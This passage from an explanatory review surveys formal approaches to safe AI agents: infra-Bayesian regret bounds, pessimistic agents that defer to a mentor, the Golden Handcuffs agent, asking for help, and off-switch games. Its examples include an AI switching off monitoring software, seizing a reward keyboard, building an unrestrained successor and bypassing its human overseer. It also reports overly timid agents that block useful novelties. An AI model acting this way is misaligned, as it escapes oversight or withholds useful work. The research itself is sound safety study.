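Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on *Newcomb's problem*, in which a predictor has guessed the agent's choice in advance. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability *r*, taking only the opaque box earns 10*r* on average and taking both earns 11 − 10*r*, so taking only the opaque box is better when *r* is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly at every accuracy. But the researchers had told it the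 payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it faced no Knightian uncertainty. An expected-utility maximiser that compared whole policies would have chosen the same way.

The general infra-Bayesian theory handles problems in which a predictor anticipates the agent's policy with the *Nirvana trick*. The agent's set contains one environment for each policy the predictor might expect, and in each, departing from the expected policy brings an enormous reward. The worst case is therefore always an environment in which the prediction is correct, so the agent plans as if the predictor could see its policy.

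### Regret bounds

The experiments use a few hypotheses that the researchers chose by hand. For larger classes, theorists try to prove that an agent's regret grows slowly, but partial hypotheses force them to redefine regret. If a hypothesis allows many environments, it doesn't determine how much the best policy would earn. It does determine how much a policy can guarantee. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, therefore compares the agent with the best guarantee:

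regret after T rounds = T × V − the agent's expected total reward

V is the highest expected reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. The bound must hold in every environment that fits this hypothesis, including those that change over time or react to the agent's past choices.

Kosoy concedes that this is a weaker standard than comparing the agent with the best fixed choice in hindsight. But the stronger standard can be hopeless to meet. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of problems in which regret by that standard grows exponentially with the number of steps in an episode.

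In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent sets a city's traffic lights each day. The people in one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown to the agent, while the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. The agent can learn the total and assume the worst about the split. Its regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of days, apart from logarithmic factors, so its average regret per day tends to zero.

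The proof needs four assumptions:

- A hypothesis restricts only the average outcome of each arm, not the rest of its distribution.
- The restriction takes the form of linear equations, such as "trips to the beach plus trips to the cinema equal this constant".
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and doesn't change too abruptly.
- A limited number of parameters distinguish the hypotheses from one another, and they enter the equations linearly.

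The number of arms can be infinite. But the bound becomes useless if the averages that a hypothesis allows barely touch the edge of what is possible, and Kosoy proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence entirely. If the hypotheses are far enough apart in a certain sense, regret grows only logarithmically.

The second assumption is the most restrictive for a cautious designer, who might want to use inequalities such as "this medicine helps at least 60 percent of patients". Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses of roughly this kind, with arms in D dimensions, for which regret must grow at least as fast as T raised to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). With 21 dimensions the power is 0.9, so the agent learns very slowly.

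Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to agents that take several actions in a row. Their learner forecasts with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. Another bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates rewards. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. This means no bettor can profit forever, so the forecasts can't stay inaccurate or too optimistic for long.

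For episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, their regret bound after T episodes is roughly H√(S³AT), while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The bound holds if the environment fits some model in the class and the rewards in an episode are suitably bounded. The algorithm is too slow to run on large problems.

Computation time may remain an obstacle. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak presented the first fast learner for a case of this kind, with regret that again grows roughly as the square root of T. It requires linear equations like those in the earlier work, and the arms and the outcomes must each form a ball. When the outcomes form a simplex, the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. Working out the best arm would be hard even for an agent that knew the true hypothesis.

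All these results also assume that each round or episode starts afresh, so a mistake reduces the reward only in that round or episode. They show that an agent can learn despite Knightian uncertainty, but not that it can learn safely where mistakes have permanent effects. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical assessment from 2023, described the general guarantees then available as "pretty weak" but suggested that the theory might be a step in the right direction. The later bounds are much stronger, but apply only to narrow classes of hypotheses.

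### Whether the problem has only moved

A sceptic can object that worst-case evaluation only shifts the difficulty to choosing hypotheses. An infra-Bayesian agent does not need a complete description of the world, but the bounds hold only if one of its partial descriptions is true.

This requirement is much easier to meet. A designer may know how heavy a robot's arm is even if they could never write down how people behave around the robot. The designer can always meet the requirement with the hypothesis that anything may happen, but then the agent can guarantee nothing better than the worst possible outcome. A better guarantee needs hypotheses that are both true and informative, and these can't be derived from the theory.

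In the interval bandit, the agent's only hypothesis was the allowed range, so no evidence could improve its choices. Suppose its designer had added the hypothesis that the first arm pays with probability 0.7 in every round. As Appel and Kosoy note, several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret must earn at least about as much as the best guarantee among the true ones. If the added hypothesis were true, such an agent would have to earn close to 0.7 per round on average. This partly answers Soares's complaint that a maxmin agent has to play defensively forever. The agent can exploit a friendly environment, but only through regularities that its hypotheses describe.

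Adding hypotheses can also do harm by making the agent reckless, even when the designer meant to make it more careful. Suppose the agent in the trap bandit has one pull left and knows which arm pays more. With only the safe and risky worlds in its set, it picks the lower-paying arm, which is worth 0.3 at worst. If the designer adds a third world in which both arms carry the trap, the lower-paying arm is worth −9.7 at worst and the better-paying one −9.3. The agent then picks the better-paying arm, even though only that arm carries the trap in the risky world.

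A weighted mixture solves this. If the designer gives the third world a probability of 1 percent and leaves the other two unweighted, the lower-paying arm is worth about 0.2 and the better-paying one still −9.3, so the agent again avoids the trap. But the designer must now judge how likely the third world is, the sort of judgement the unweighted set was meant to avoid. An expected-utility maximiser also needs a probability that only the better-paying arm is trapped, and here any figure above 4 percent leads to the same choice.

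## Agents that plan for the worst plausible world model

The designer of an infra-Bayesian agent has to decide which possibilities get probabilities and which go into an unweighted set. In Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the agent's own beliefs determine the set. The agent gives every world model a probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and plans for the worst of the models that remain plausible. It can also defer to a mentor, who may be a human or a trusted policy. Cohen and Hutter proved that such an agent, if pessimistic enough, probably never causes an event of a given kind for the first time, even if nobody has told it which events would be bad.

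### Choosing the set by posterior weight

The agent starts with a countable list of world models, each with a positive prior. At every step it ranks them by posterior and takes models from the top until their combined posterior exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The value of a policy under one model is

V = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the future rewards, each between 0 and 1. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less, and multiplying by 1 − γ keeps V between 0 and 1. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over the selected models. This is maxmin expected utility with a set of priors that changes as evidence comes in.

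Suppose the program that manages a company's servers has these beliefs, with the remaining 1 percent of its posterior spread over many other models. The last two columns give the value of the best plan that starts with each action.

| World model | Posterior | Delete old logs | Move them to a spare disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the logs | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Billing software reads them | 0.07 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
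| The spare disk is faulty and crashes the server | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An expected-utility maximiser would delete the logs, because deleting them has an expected value of at least 0.84 and moving them at most 0.79. With β at 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers only the top model and also deletes them. With β at 0.95, it considers two models and moves the logs, because deleting them is worth only 0.2 at worst. With β at 0.98, it considers all three and goes back to deleting them, because moving them is now worth only 0.1 at worst. A higher β therefore doesn't make every choice safer, and the case for a high β has to come from the theorem below.

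The agent recalculates its plan at every step and ignores cases that the evidence has ruled out, so it lacks the infra-Bayesian agent's protection against changing its mind. If its set included models of the bent coin at 0.4 and 0.6, it would lose money to the matching-coins money pump. The approximate algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix avoids this trap because it looks for the worst model separately at each future step, as an agent with a rectangular set would.

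### When the agent asks its mentor

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it needs a mentor to show it what works. The agent keeps a second posterior, over models of how the mentor behaves, and updates it whenever the mentor acts. At each step it samples one world model and one mentor model from their posteriors and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

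With β at 0.98, the server program's best worst-case value is 0.2. Suppose the program assigns probability 1 to the mentor moving the logs. In 97 percent of draws, it samples a world where moving them is worth 0.8, which is 0.6 more than its best worst-case value. The random amount is below that gap in 30 percent of cases, so the program defers about 29 percent of the time and otherwise deletes the logs itself. This rule makes the agent learn from a mentor who may know better, but it doesn't reliably stop a dangerous action.

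A separate rule does more for safety. If every policy has a worst-case value of 0, the agent always defers. Without this rule, it would have to break a tie between actions that might all be disastrous.

For this rule to stop applying eventually, the designers must keep the real rewards at or above some positive minimum. The agent doesn't know about this minimum, but it never sees a reward of 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that it then meets the all-zero case only finitely many times. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, michaelcohen (2020) writes that if the designers let rewards fall to 0, only the performance results fail, and the safety result still holds.

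### Why unprecedented events look worthless

An event, in the theorem, is any set of histories that end with an action, such as all those in which the program has just erased the customer database. Call the event E, and suppose it has never happened. Among the agent's world models is a copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 for ever. Write *w* for the true world's prior and *c* for the copy's prior divided by *w*. The proof goes as follows:

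1. Until E happens, the copy and the true world give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore keeps the copy's posterior at exactly *c* times the true world's.
2. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined posterior below 1 − β. So if the copy's posterior is above 1 − β, the copy must be in the set.
3. While the copy is in the set, any policy that causes E now is worth 0 at worst. If some other policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers. Either way, the agent doesn't cause E itself.
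4. The agent can therefore cause E only if the true world's posterior has fallen to (1 − β)/*c* or lower. Evidence can mislead, so this is possible, but it is unlikely. One divided by the true world's posterior behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, and the chance that such a fortune ever grows *k*-fold is at most 1/*k*. So the true world's posterior ever falls to *w*/*k* with a probability of at most 1/*k*.

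Setting *k* to *cw*/(1 − β) gives the result:

Probability that the agent never causes E for the first time ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(*cw*)

The mentor may still cause E, but if the mentor never would, E probably never happens. The mentor's task is less demanding than that of a human who watches the agent and blocks bad actions, because the mentor only has to act safely and doesn't have to recognise every sequence of actions that would end badly.

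Suppose *cw* is 0.001. To be 99 percent sure that the agent won't cause E, the designer needs (1 − β)/0.001 to be at most 0.01, so β must be at least 0.99999. Even with β at 0.999, the lower bound on the probability that the agent won't cause E is zero, so the designer has no guarantee.

The designer doesn't need to describe E, only to know roughly how hard it would be for a computer to detect. That difficulty matters because the list of world models must be rich enough to include the copy, which has to check for E at every step. michaelcohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead", which nobody could define formally. One choice of β also covers many events, because if the true world's posterior stays high enough to protect against one event, it protects against every event with an equal or larger *c*.

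However, *c* can be extremely small. Many theorists use priors that halve with each extra bit in a world model's program. If a test for E adds 100 bits, about as much as a dozen typed characters, *c* is roughly 10⁻³⁰, and 99 percent assurance requires 1 − β to be below 10⁻³². A test for human extinction would surely take more than a dozen characters. The prior *w* is less of a problem, as Cohen and Hutter point out, because the mentor can act alone for a while before the agent starts. If that raised the true world's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, 1 − β could be 50 times larger. But this period would not change *c*, because the copy fits the mentor's history exactly as well as the true world does.

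The protection against E also ends once E has happened. If the mentor deletes one folder of old logs and nothing goes wrong, that refutes the copy in which any deletion ends all reward. To stop the agent from deleting a folder that the company's lawyers need, the designer has to rely on a copy in which a more specific event ends all reward, and that copy will usually have a smaller *c*.

The proof depends heavily on the worst-case rule. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, a copy with a posterior of 0.001 lowers the expected reward from causing E by at most 0.001. An expected-utility maximiser with these beliefs would cause E for any larger gain. Under the worst-case rule, the same copy makes causing E worthless. But an expected-utility maximiser could be similarly cautious if it thought that causing E might lose it thousands of times more reward than it could gain. In *Golden Handcuffs make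 safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) later proved a comparable guarantee for an agent that maximises expected reward but considers very large negative rewards possible.

Two further results follow from the theorem. With a probability that approaches 1 as β does, the agent never takes an action that the mentor would have no chance of taking, provided a computer could check this easily enough. With the same probability as in the main bound, the agent never sees E as a useful step towards later reward. For example, if nobody has ever switched off the company's monitoring software, the agent expects to gain nothing from a plan that involves switching it off.

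michaelcohen also gives an informal argument that needs much less pessimism. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about its reward. Either the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If the agent gives the keyboard hypothesis a probability of 0.9, seizing the keyboard might be worth 1 under that hypothesis and 0.05 under the other, for an expected value of 0.905. Honest work might be worth 0.8 under both. An expected-utility maximiser would seize the keyboard, but an agent with β at 0.95 has both hypotheses in its set and keeps working.

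This example illustrates well how planning for the worst case over hypotheses can discourage reward hacking, though it assumes that the hypothesis about satisfied operators is among the plausible ones. If past rewards always matched the keys but sometimes failed to match the operators' satisfaction, the evidence would favour the keyboard hypothesis, and the agent could stop considering the hypothesis that restrains it. Cohen and Hutter say they haven't settled the matter.

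### Matching the mentor without copying it

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy approaches or exceeds the value of the mentor's, and the probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches 0. Both results hold for any β below 1, as long as the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses.

As the agent gathers observations, a false world model's predictions about them either converge to the truth or its posterior goes to 0. In the long run, then, all the models the agent still finds plausible correctly predict what will happen under the policy it is following. If the mentor's way of acting kept looking clearly better than the agent's own, the agent would keep deferring some of the time and would see what the mentor's actions lead to. Its models would then come to agree about those actions as well, and the worst-case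 value of those actions would rise until the agent chose them itself.

These results give no rate, so they don't show how long the agent takes to catch up. Cohen and Hutter note that ordinary regret bounds are impossible in worlds this general, because an agent can fall into traps it can't escape. The results also compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. An agent that erased the database in its first week can therefore match a mentor who takes over in the second week, since neither can recover the data. Only the safety theorem rules that out. Even if the probability of deferring approaches 0, the agent may still defer infinitely many times, at longer and longer intervals.

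An agent that defers to a mentor and avoids anything the mentor would never do does not always become a pure imitator as β approaches 1. Cohen and Hutter found a simple case where it doesn't. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0.5, so the mentor averages 0.75. Whatever β is, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run.

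The agent's value has to approach at least 0.75 from every point in its history, including the moments just before it picks tails. If γ is 0.9, a strictly alternating sequence that starts with tails is worth only about 0.74, because the lower reward comes first and so counts for more. The agent therefore has to pick extra heads after each tails to compensate. The theorem proves only that the agent beats the mentor by some margin, not that it always picks heads. A designer who wants the agent to behave like the mentor has to build in imitation directly, as pessimistic imitators do.

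The same example shows a gap in the safety guarantee. Suppose an observer is trying to tell whether the coin is fair or slightly biased towards heads, and E is the moment the observer becomes 99 percent sure that it is biased. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen. With the pessimistic agent, E happens with probability 1. Yet when β is high enough for the theorem to cover E, the agent is unlikely to make the final choice that causes it. The mentor probably makes that choice, after the agent has made the count of heads almost high enough to trigger E.

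The theorem thus restricts who takes the last step towards an event, but not who takes the earlier steps. A mentor who would never cause a disaster from a normal starting point might still cause one from a situation the agent has created. michaelcohen partly answers this by noting that "an action that will probably lead to E later" is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to it. But predicting E is usually harder than detecting it, so the designer would need a larger class of world models and probably a higher β.

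### Robust Markov decision processes and Gaskett's result

Engineers were already planning for the worst model in simpler settings. In a *Markov decision process*, the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a *robust* Markov decision process, some of the transition probabilities are uncertain, and the designer supplies a set that should contain them. The agent maximises its expected return under the worst member of the set. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes this as a way to protect physical systems from errors in a model estimated from noisy or limited data.

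Robust planning is far more practical than Cohen and Hutter's agent and has fast approximations, but it requires roughly accurate probabilities for every state. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent can get these only by observing every state, including the failures it is supposed to avoid. An environment with a fixed, finite list of states also can't represent a kind of failure that nobody thought to list. Their own agent can represent new kinds of failure because its world models may depend on the whole history, but this generality also makes it so hard to compute.

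García and Fernández cite two papers from 2012 showing that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to an ordinary one in which the agent maximises the expected value of an exponential utility function. Similarly, under Hansen and Sargent's penalty, caution about the model is equivalent to a more risk-averse utility function. A designer can therefore get this kind of robustness from an agent that still maximises expected utility.

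An older rule is much more pessimistic. In 1994 Matthias Heger proposed Q̂-learning, a method that ranks actions by the worst return that chance could produce, even if the odds are known and that return is very unlikely. In one of his examples, ignoring a small term that both policies share, one policy has an expected return of 311 but could yield as little as 44, while the other always yields 310. Heger's rule selects the sure 310. That seems sensible here, but the rule, like maximin, would make the same choice however high the first policy's expected return was.

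In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested Heger's method in a simulated world with a cliff and partly random movement, and found that such extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. The agent never reached its goal. Gaskett then tried a compromise that values each future step by a weighted average of the best and worst next actions, much as Hurwicz's rule does for outcomes. With equal weights, the agent was as pessimistic as Heger's, although it sometimes reached the goal. Gaskett's β, the weight on the worst action, is unrelated to the β in Cohen and Hutter's agent.

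Gaskett's result doesn't apply directly to Cohen and Hutter's agent, which averages over chance within each world model, so a known one-in-a-million risk of slipping wouldn't stop it from walking near a cliff. But as β approaches 1, its set grows to include models in which walking near cliffs is fatal for some reason the evidence hasn't yet ruled out, and the agent may then be just as timid. Existing methods for safe exploration also often produce overly conservative policies, according to Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues in *Safe But Not Sorry*.

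### The price of a high β

Both the safety theorem and the performance results assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter make this assumption easy to accept by letting the agent's list contain every world model that a computer could approximate. But no real machine can search such a list, and michaelcohen says that the agent is not tractable. A designer who cuts the list to a manageable size may leave out the true world. The proof then fails at its first step, because the dangerous copy must be a copy of a true world on the list. Infra-Bayesian agents need only a true partial description of the world, though nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for them.

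michaelcohen suggests approximating the search for the worst case with an adversary that looks for a simple world model which fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look foolish. This seems a sensible way to find flaws in a plan. It wouldn't inherit the theorem, however, because the adversary might miss the one model that matters.

Even with unlimited computing power, the agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones. For each unprecedented event, whether a plague or a cure for a disease, the list contains a copy of the world in which the event leads to zero reward. If the two are equally easy to detect, the same β blocks both. A mentor can lift the block on a cure by producing it first, but the agent is then little help with discoveries the mentor couldn't make alone.

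Cohen and Hutter still expect the agent to outperform a human mentor at many tasks. They argue informally that an agent with β at 0.99 should act on any pattern in its observations that is more than 99 percent likely to be real, and that people very often miss such patterns. This is plausible at that β, but in the example above, 99 percent assurance against even a simple event required a β of 0.99999, and far fewer patterns are more than 99.999 percent likely to be real.

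A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and Cohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to trust. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post that an agent with a β high enough to be safe might always defer to its mentor, and so be useless. Shah compared the proposal to impact measures, which penalise an agent for having large effects on the world. He doubted whether any method that ignores what people value could both rule out every catastrophe and stay useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

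The probability that the agent defers to the mentor approaches 0 over time for every β below 1, so it can't defer forever, but the proof gives no bound on how long this takes. With β at 0.99999, the agent must gather enough evidence to push nearly every model in which ordinary actions end in disaster into the last 0.001% of its posterior. Until then, it may leave most of the work to the mentor.

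## Handing control to a human or trusted policy in novel situations

The pessimistic agent of 2020 defers to its mentor when every plan looks worthless in the worst plausible world model. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen described a simpler agent that maximises ordinary expected value under a single prior, without looking for a worst case, and yields to a mentor when its own prospects look bad enough. They named it the Golden Handcuffs agent because it earns so much from familiar behaviour that it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new.

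### A prior that allows a huge loss

The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. At each step the agent calculates the expected value of its best plan, scaled so that receiving a reward of 1 forever has a value of 1. If that value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the action for that step.

Suppose the agent gives a probability *p* to a permanent loss that begins now, whatever it does. Its best plan is then worth at most

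(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)*p*

If L is 999, this comes to −1 when *p* is 0.002, so a 0.2 percent chance of permanent loss is enough to make the agent defer.

When only some plans carry the risk, the agent can avoid them without help. Suppose the program that manages a company's servers could raise its reward from 0.8 to 1 by switching off the monitoring software. With L at 999, the program leaves the software on if it sees more than a 0.02 percent chance that switching it off would cause the permanent loss.

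A designer could get the same effect by keeping the prior's range at 0 to 1 and squeezing the real rewards into the top thousandth of it.

### Novelty as a short program

As the agent keeps receiving rewards of 0 or more, it becomes confident that familiar behaviour won't bring the loss, but it can't become confident about a situation unlike any it has met. Ebtekar and Cohen measure this novelty with *stopping complexity*. A moment's stopping complexity is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and halts at exactly that moment and no earlier.

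A moment is novel if a short program can halt at it. "Halt when someone first erases the customer database" is a short program, so the moment after the first erasure is novel. An ordinary Tuesday afternoon usually has no short description that distinguishes it from other moments, so only a long program could halt there. This measure doesn't always match what a person would find remarkable. The millionth step is fairly novel because a short program can count steps and halt at one million.

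The safety proof uses copies of the world, as the 2020 proof did. The prior covers every world model that a computer could approximate, and a model's probability halves with each extra bit in its program. For every program that halts at the present moment, the prior therefore includes a world that behaves normally until the program halts and then gives a reward of −L forever. The agent's history again gives no evidence against these copies. If one of the programs is short enough relative to the size of L, these worlds lower the value of every plan to −1 or below, and the agent defers.

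The resulting theorem is about any event E that a computer can check for. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell whether E has just happened. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own plan never causes E until a mentor has caused it. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event.

This improves on the 2020 guarantee by holding with certainty, rather than with a probability that depends on the true world's prior. The proof also doesn't use the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. And the protection can continue after E first occurs. If L is a thousand times the minimum, the agent's own plan can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences, so one careless act by a mentor doesn't free the agent to repeat it.

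However, the required L is enormous. An L of 999 covers only events for which K(E) + C is below 10 bits, which is too few bits to describe anything a designer would worry about. If K(E) + C is 100 bits, L has to be above 10³⁰.

### How much work the mentors do

To learn what the mentors know, the agent also occasionally hands control to a randomly chosen mentor. In the version that Ebtekar and Cohen analyse, a handover begins at step *t* with probability *t*^(−1/3) and lasts ln *t* / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. They prove a bound on the agent's regret against its best mentor. For any ε above 0, the number of steps up to T at which some mentor would do better by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε). The bound does not cover mentors whom the agent almost never picks. Cohen and Hutter had proved that the 2020 agent would eventually catch up with its mentor, but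 not how fast.

The spells become rarer, but only slowly. With γ at 0.99, an agent that has taken a million steps starts a spell about once every hundred steps it takes on its own, and each spell lasts about 230 steps, so the mentors still act about 70 percent of the time. After a billion steps, they act about a quarter of the time.

The safety rule adds more work. If *w* is the true world's prior, the expected number of steps at which the rule makes the agent defer is at most

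L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/*w*)

With L at 999, γ at 0.99 and *w* at 2^(−20), the bound is 999 × 100 × 13.9, or about 1.4 million steps. At one action per second, a mentor would have to work for 16 days without a break. That might be acceptable for an agent that then runs for years, and the real number could be much lower. But the bound is proportional to L, so for the 100-bit event it is about 10³³ steps. The regret bound grows even faster with L, because it contains terms proportional to L². With L at 999 and a single mentor, it is uninformative until the agent has taken more than 10²³ steps.

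Ebtekar and Cohen point out several other limits. No computer can run the agent exactly, although they hope neural networks can approximate it. Like the 2020 agent, it blocks good novelties along with bad ones, including results that are easy to detect but take more skill to achieve than any mentor has. Its safety also depends on what the mentors do when they take over in situations it has created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

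The paper presents the agent as a way to act under Knightian uncertainty while remaining fully Bayesian, which is accurate for its planning. The agent avoids a suspicious action because the action's expected value is low, and it needs no set of priors to do so. Its deferral to a mentor, however, doesn't come from comparing expected values. The agent plans as if it would never hand over control, and a separate rule overrides it when the value of its plan falls to −1. In the worlds that trigger this rule at a novel moment, the loss occurs no matter who acts next, so an agent that only compared expected values would have no reason to call a mentor.

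### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

Ebtekar and Cohen's regret result, like the 2020 one, doesn't count harm the agent has already done, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over in the same situation. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a stricter comparison. They start the mentor and the agent in the same state, let each run separately for T steps, and define regret as the difference between their expected total rewards. If the agent locks itself in an empty room and the mentor doesn't, the regret grows at every step.

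The agent acts in a Markov decision process that may contain traps and is never reset. There can be infinitely many states, so the agent may never see the same one twice. It starts out knowing nothing about how the environment works and never sees a reward. At any step, it can ask the mentor to show it what they would do.

The most important assumption is *local generalization*, which means that advice carries over to similar states. Each state is a point in *n*-dimensional space. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another state, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's own choice in the current state by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. For example, a doctor's judgement about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also apply to a 3.1 mm spot. The agent must be able to measure these distances, and it must know a class of policies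 that includes the mentor's and isn't too complex.

The agent learns to predict the mentor's choices, partly by asking the mentor at random moments. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether it has a record of the mentor taking the same action in a state close to the current one. If it has no such record, it asks the mentor.

The proof balances the number of mistakes against their size. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2*n* + 2)) wrong predictions in T steps. It acts on one only near a state where the mentor did the same thing, so each adds at most about T^(−1/(*n* + 1)) to the chance of disaster. Together they add about T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), which shrinks as the planned run gets longer. A disaster can cost at most the whole run, or T, so regret is at most about

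T × T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)) = T^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2))

The number of questions grows at the same rate. Both are therefore a vanishing share of T, and the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such result for an environment with traps, no resets and unlimited states. How gradually depends on the number of dimensions. The figures below again leave out constants:

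| Dimensions | Regret and questions grow as | Share of steps with a question, in a run of a million | Length of run that brings the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^0.75 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | T^0.83 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 10 | T^0.95 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

Ten dimensions is very few for an agent that reads documents or looks through a camera. The numbers are so bad because the agent may have to ask a question in every region of the space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of recorded mentor decisions could make many of these questions unnecessary. They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use and needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody knows how to build.

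The agent also aims only to match its mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent can do better than its mentor. The mentor must avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one, and the agent's reward still approaches the optimum. But the result requires a finite number of states, and its regret bound grows in proportion to that number.

Plaut's agent is cautious because it won't rely on a guess too far from anything the mentor has shown it. It needs neither a prior over worlds nor a worst case over a set of them. With a good distance measure, this seems a more sensible test of novelty than the shortest halting program, since it doesn't treat the millionth step as strange just for being the millionth. But the designer has to supply the distance measure, and a bad one could make a dangerous state look familiar.

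### The off-switch game

These agents hand over control because their designers gave them a rule for when to do so. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would choose to leave a human in charge. A robot aims to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what she wants. It can bypass her by acting at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

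Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected utility of 2, and switching itself off has a utility of 0. If she knows what she wants and chooses correctly, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The robot doesn't need precise probabilities to justify waiting for a perfect overseer. Whatever the action is really worth, waiting turns out at least as well as acting or switching off. A robot that used maximin or maxmin expected utility could therefore wait too.

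If the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot does better to act at once when *e* is above 0.4. If it were 95 percent sure that the action was good, it would do better to act at once when her error rate was above 5 percent. In this example the robot waits only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. As it learns more about what she wants, it has less reason to wait. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg and colleagues worked out the robot's best choice for any beliefs about her utility and her errors, and found that it depends on just five statistics.

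Even an overseer who reasons perfectly may lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant with some code that will delete files from a user's computer. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code works on. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

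| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant waits only when it has code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since that code at worst fails harmlessly.

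Bypassing the user is good for her in this game, because the assistant shares her payoffs. But an assistant with the wrong goal might also bypass her, and she couldn't tell the two apart. If she knew everything the assistant knows, it could always wait without lowering their payoff. Short of that, Garber and colleagues show that giving the user more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two exchange a short message can each make the assistant wait less often.

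*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that a machine might not value learning, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people really prefer. The matching coins show how ambiguity aversion can cause the first problem. The fair coin represents which of two outcomes the human wants, which only she knows, and the bent coin represents the outcome that the robot's action will produce. The action costs 45 cents and is worth $1 if she gets what she wants, so to the robot, acting at once is worth 5 cents under every distribution. But if she uses maxmin expected utility, she will switch the robot off whichever outcome she wants, because her chance of getting it could be as low as 0.4, and a robot that foresees this would prefer to act without asking her.

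### Uncertainty and the cost of asking

In December 2025, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analysed the game with a robot that has to learn the human's utility from examples of her choices. The robot then proposes a new action to replace what she would otherwise do. The result depends on whether she makes errors and on whether the robot is still uncertain about her utility:

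| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no errors | Waiting ties with the best alternative | Waiting is always optimal |
| Human makes errors | Waiting is never optimal | It depends on the amounts of error and uncertainty |

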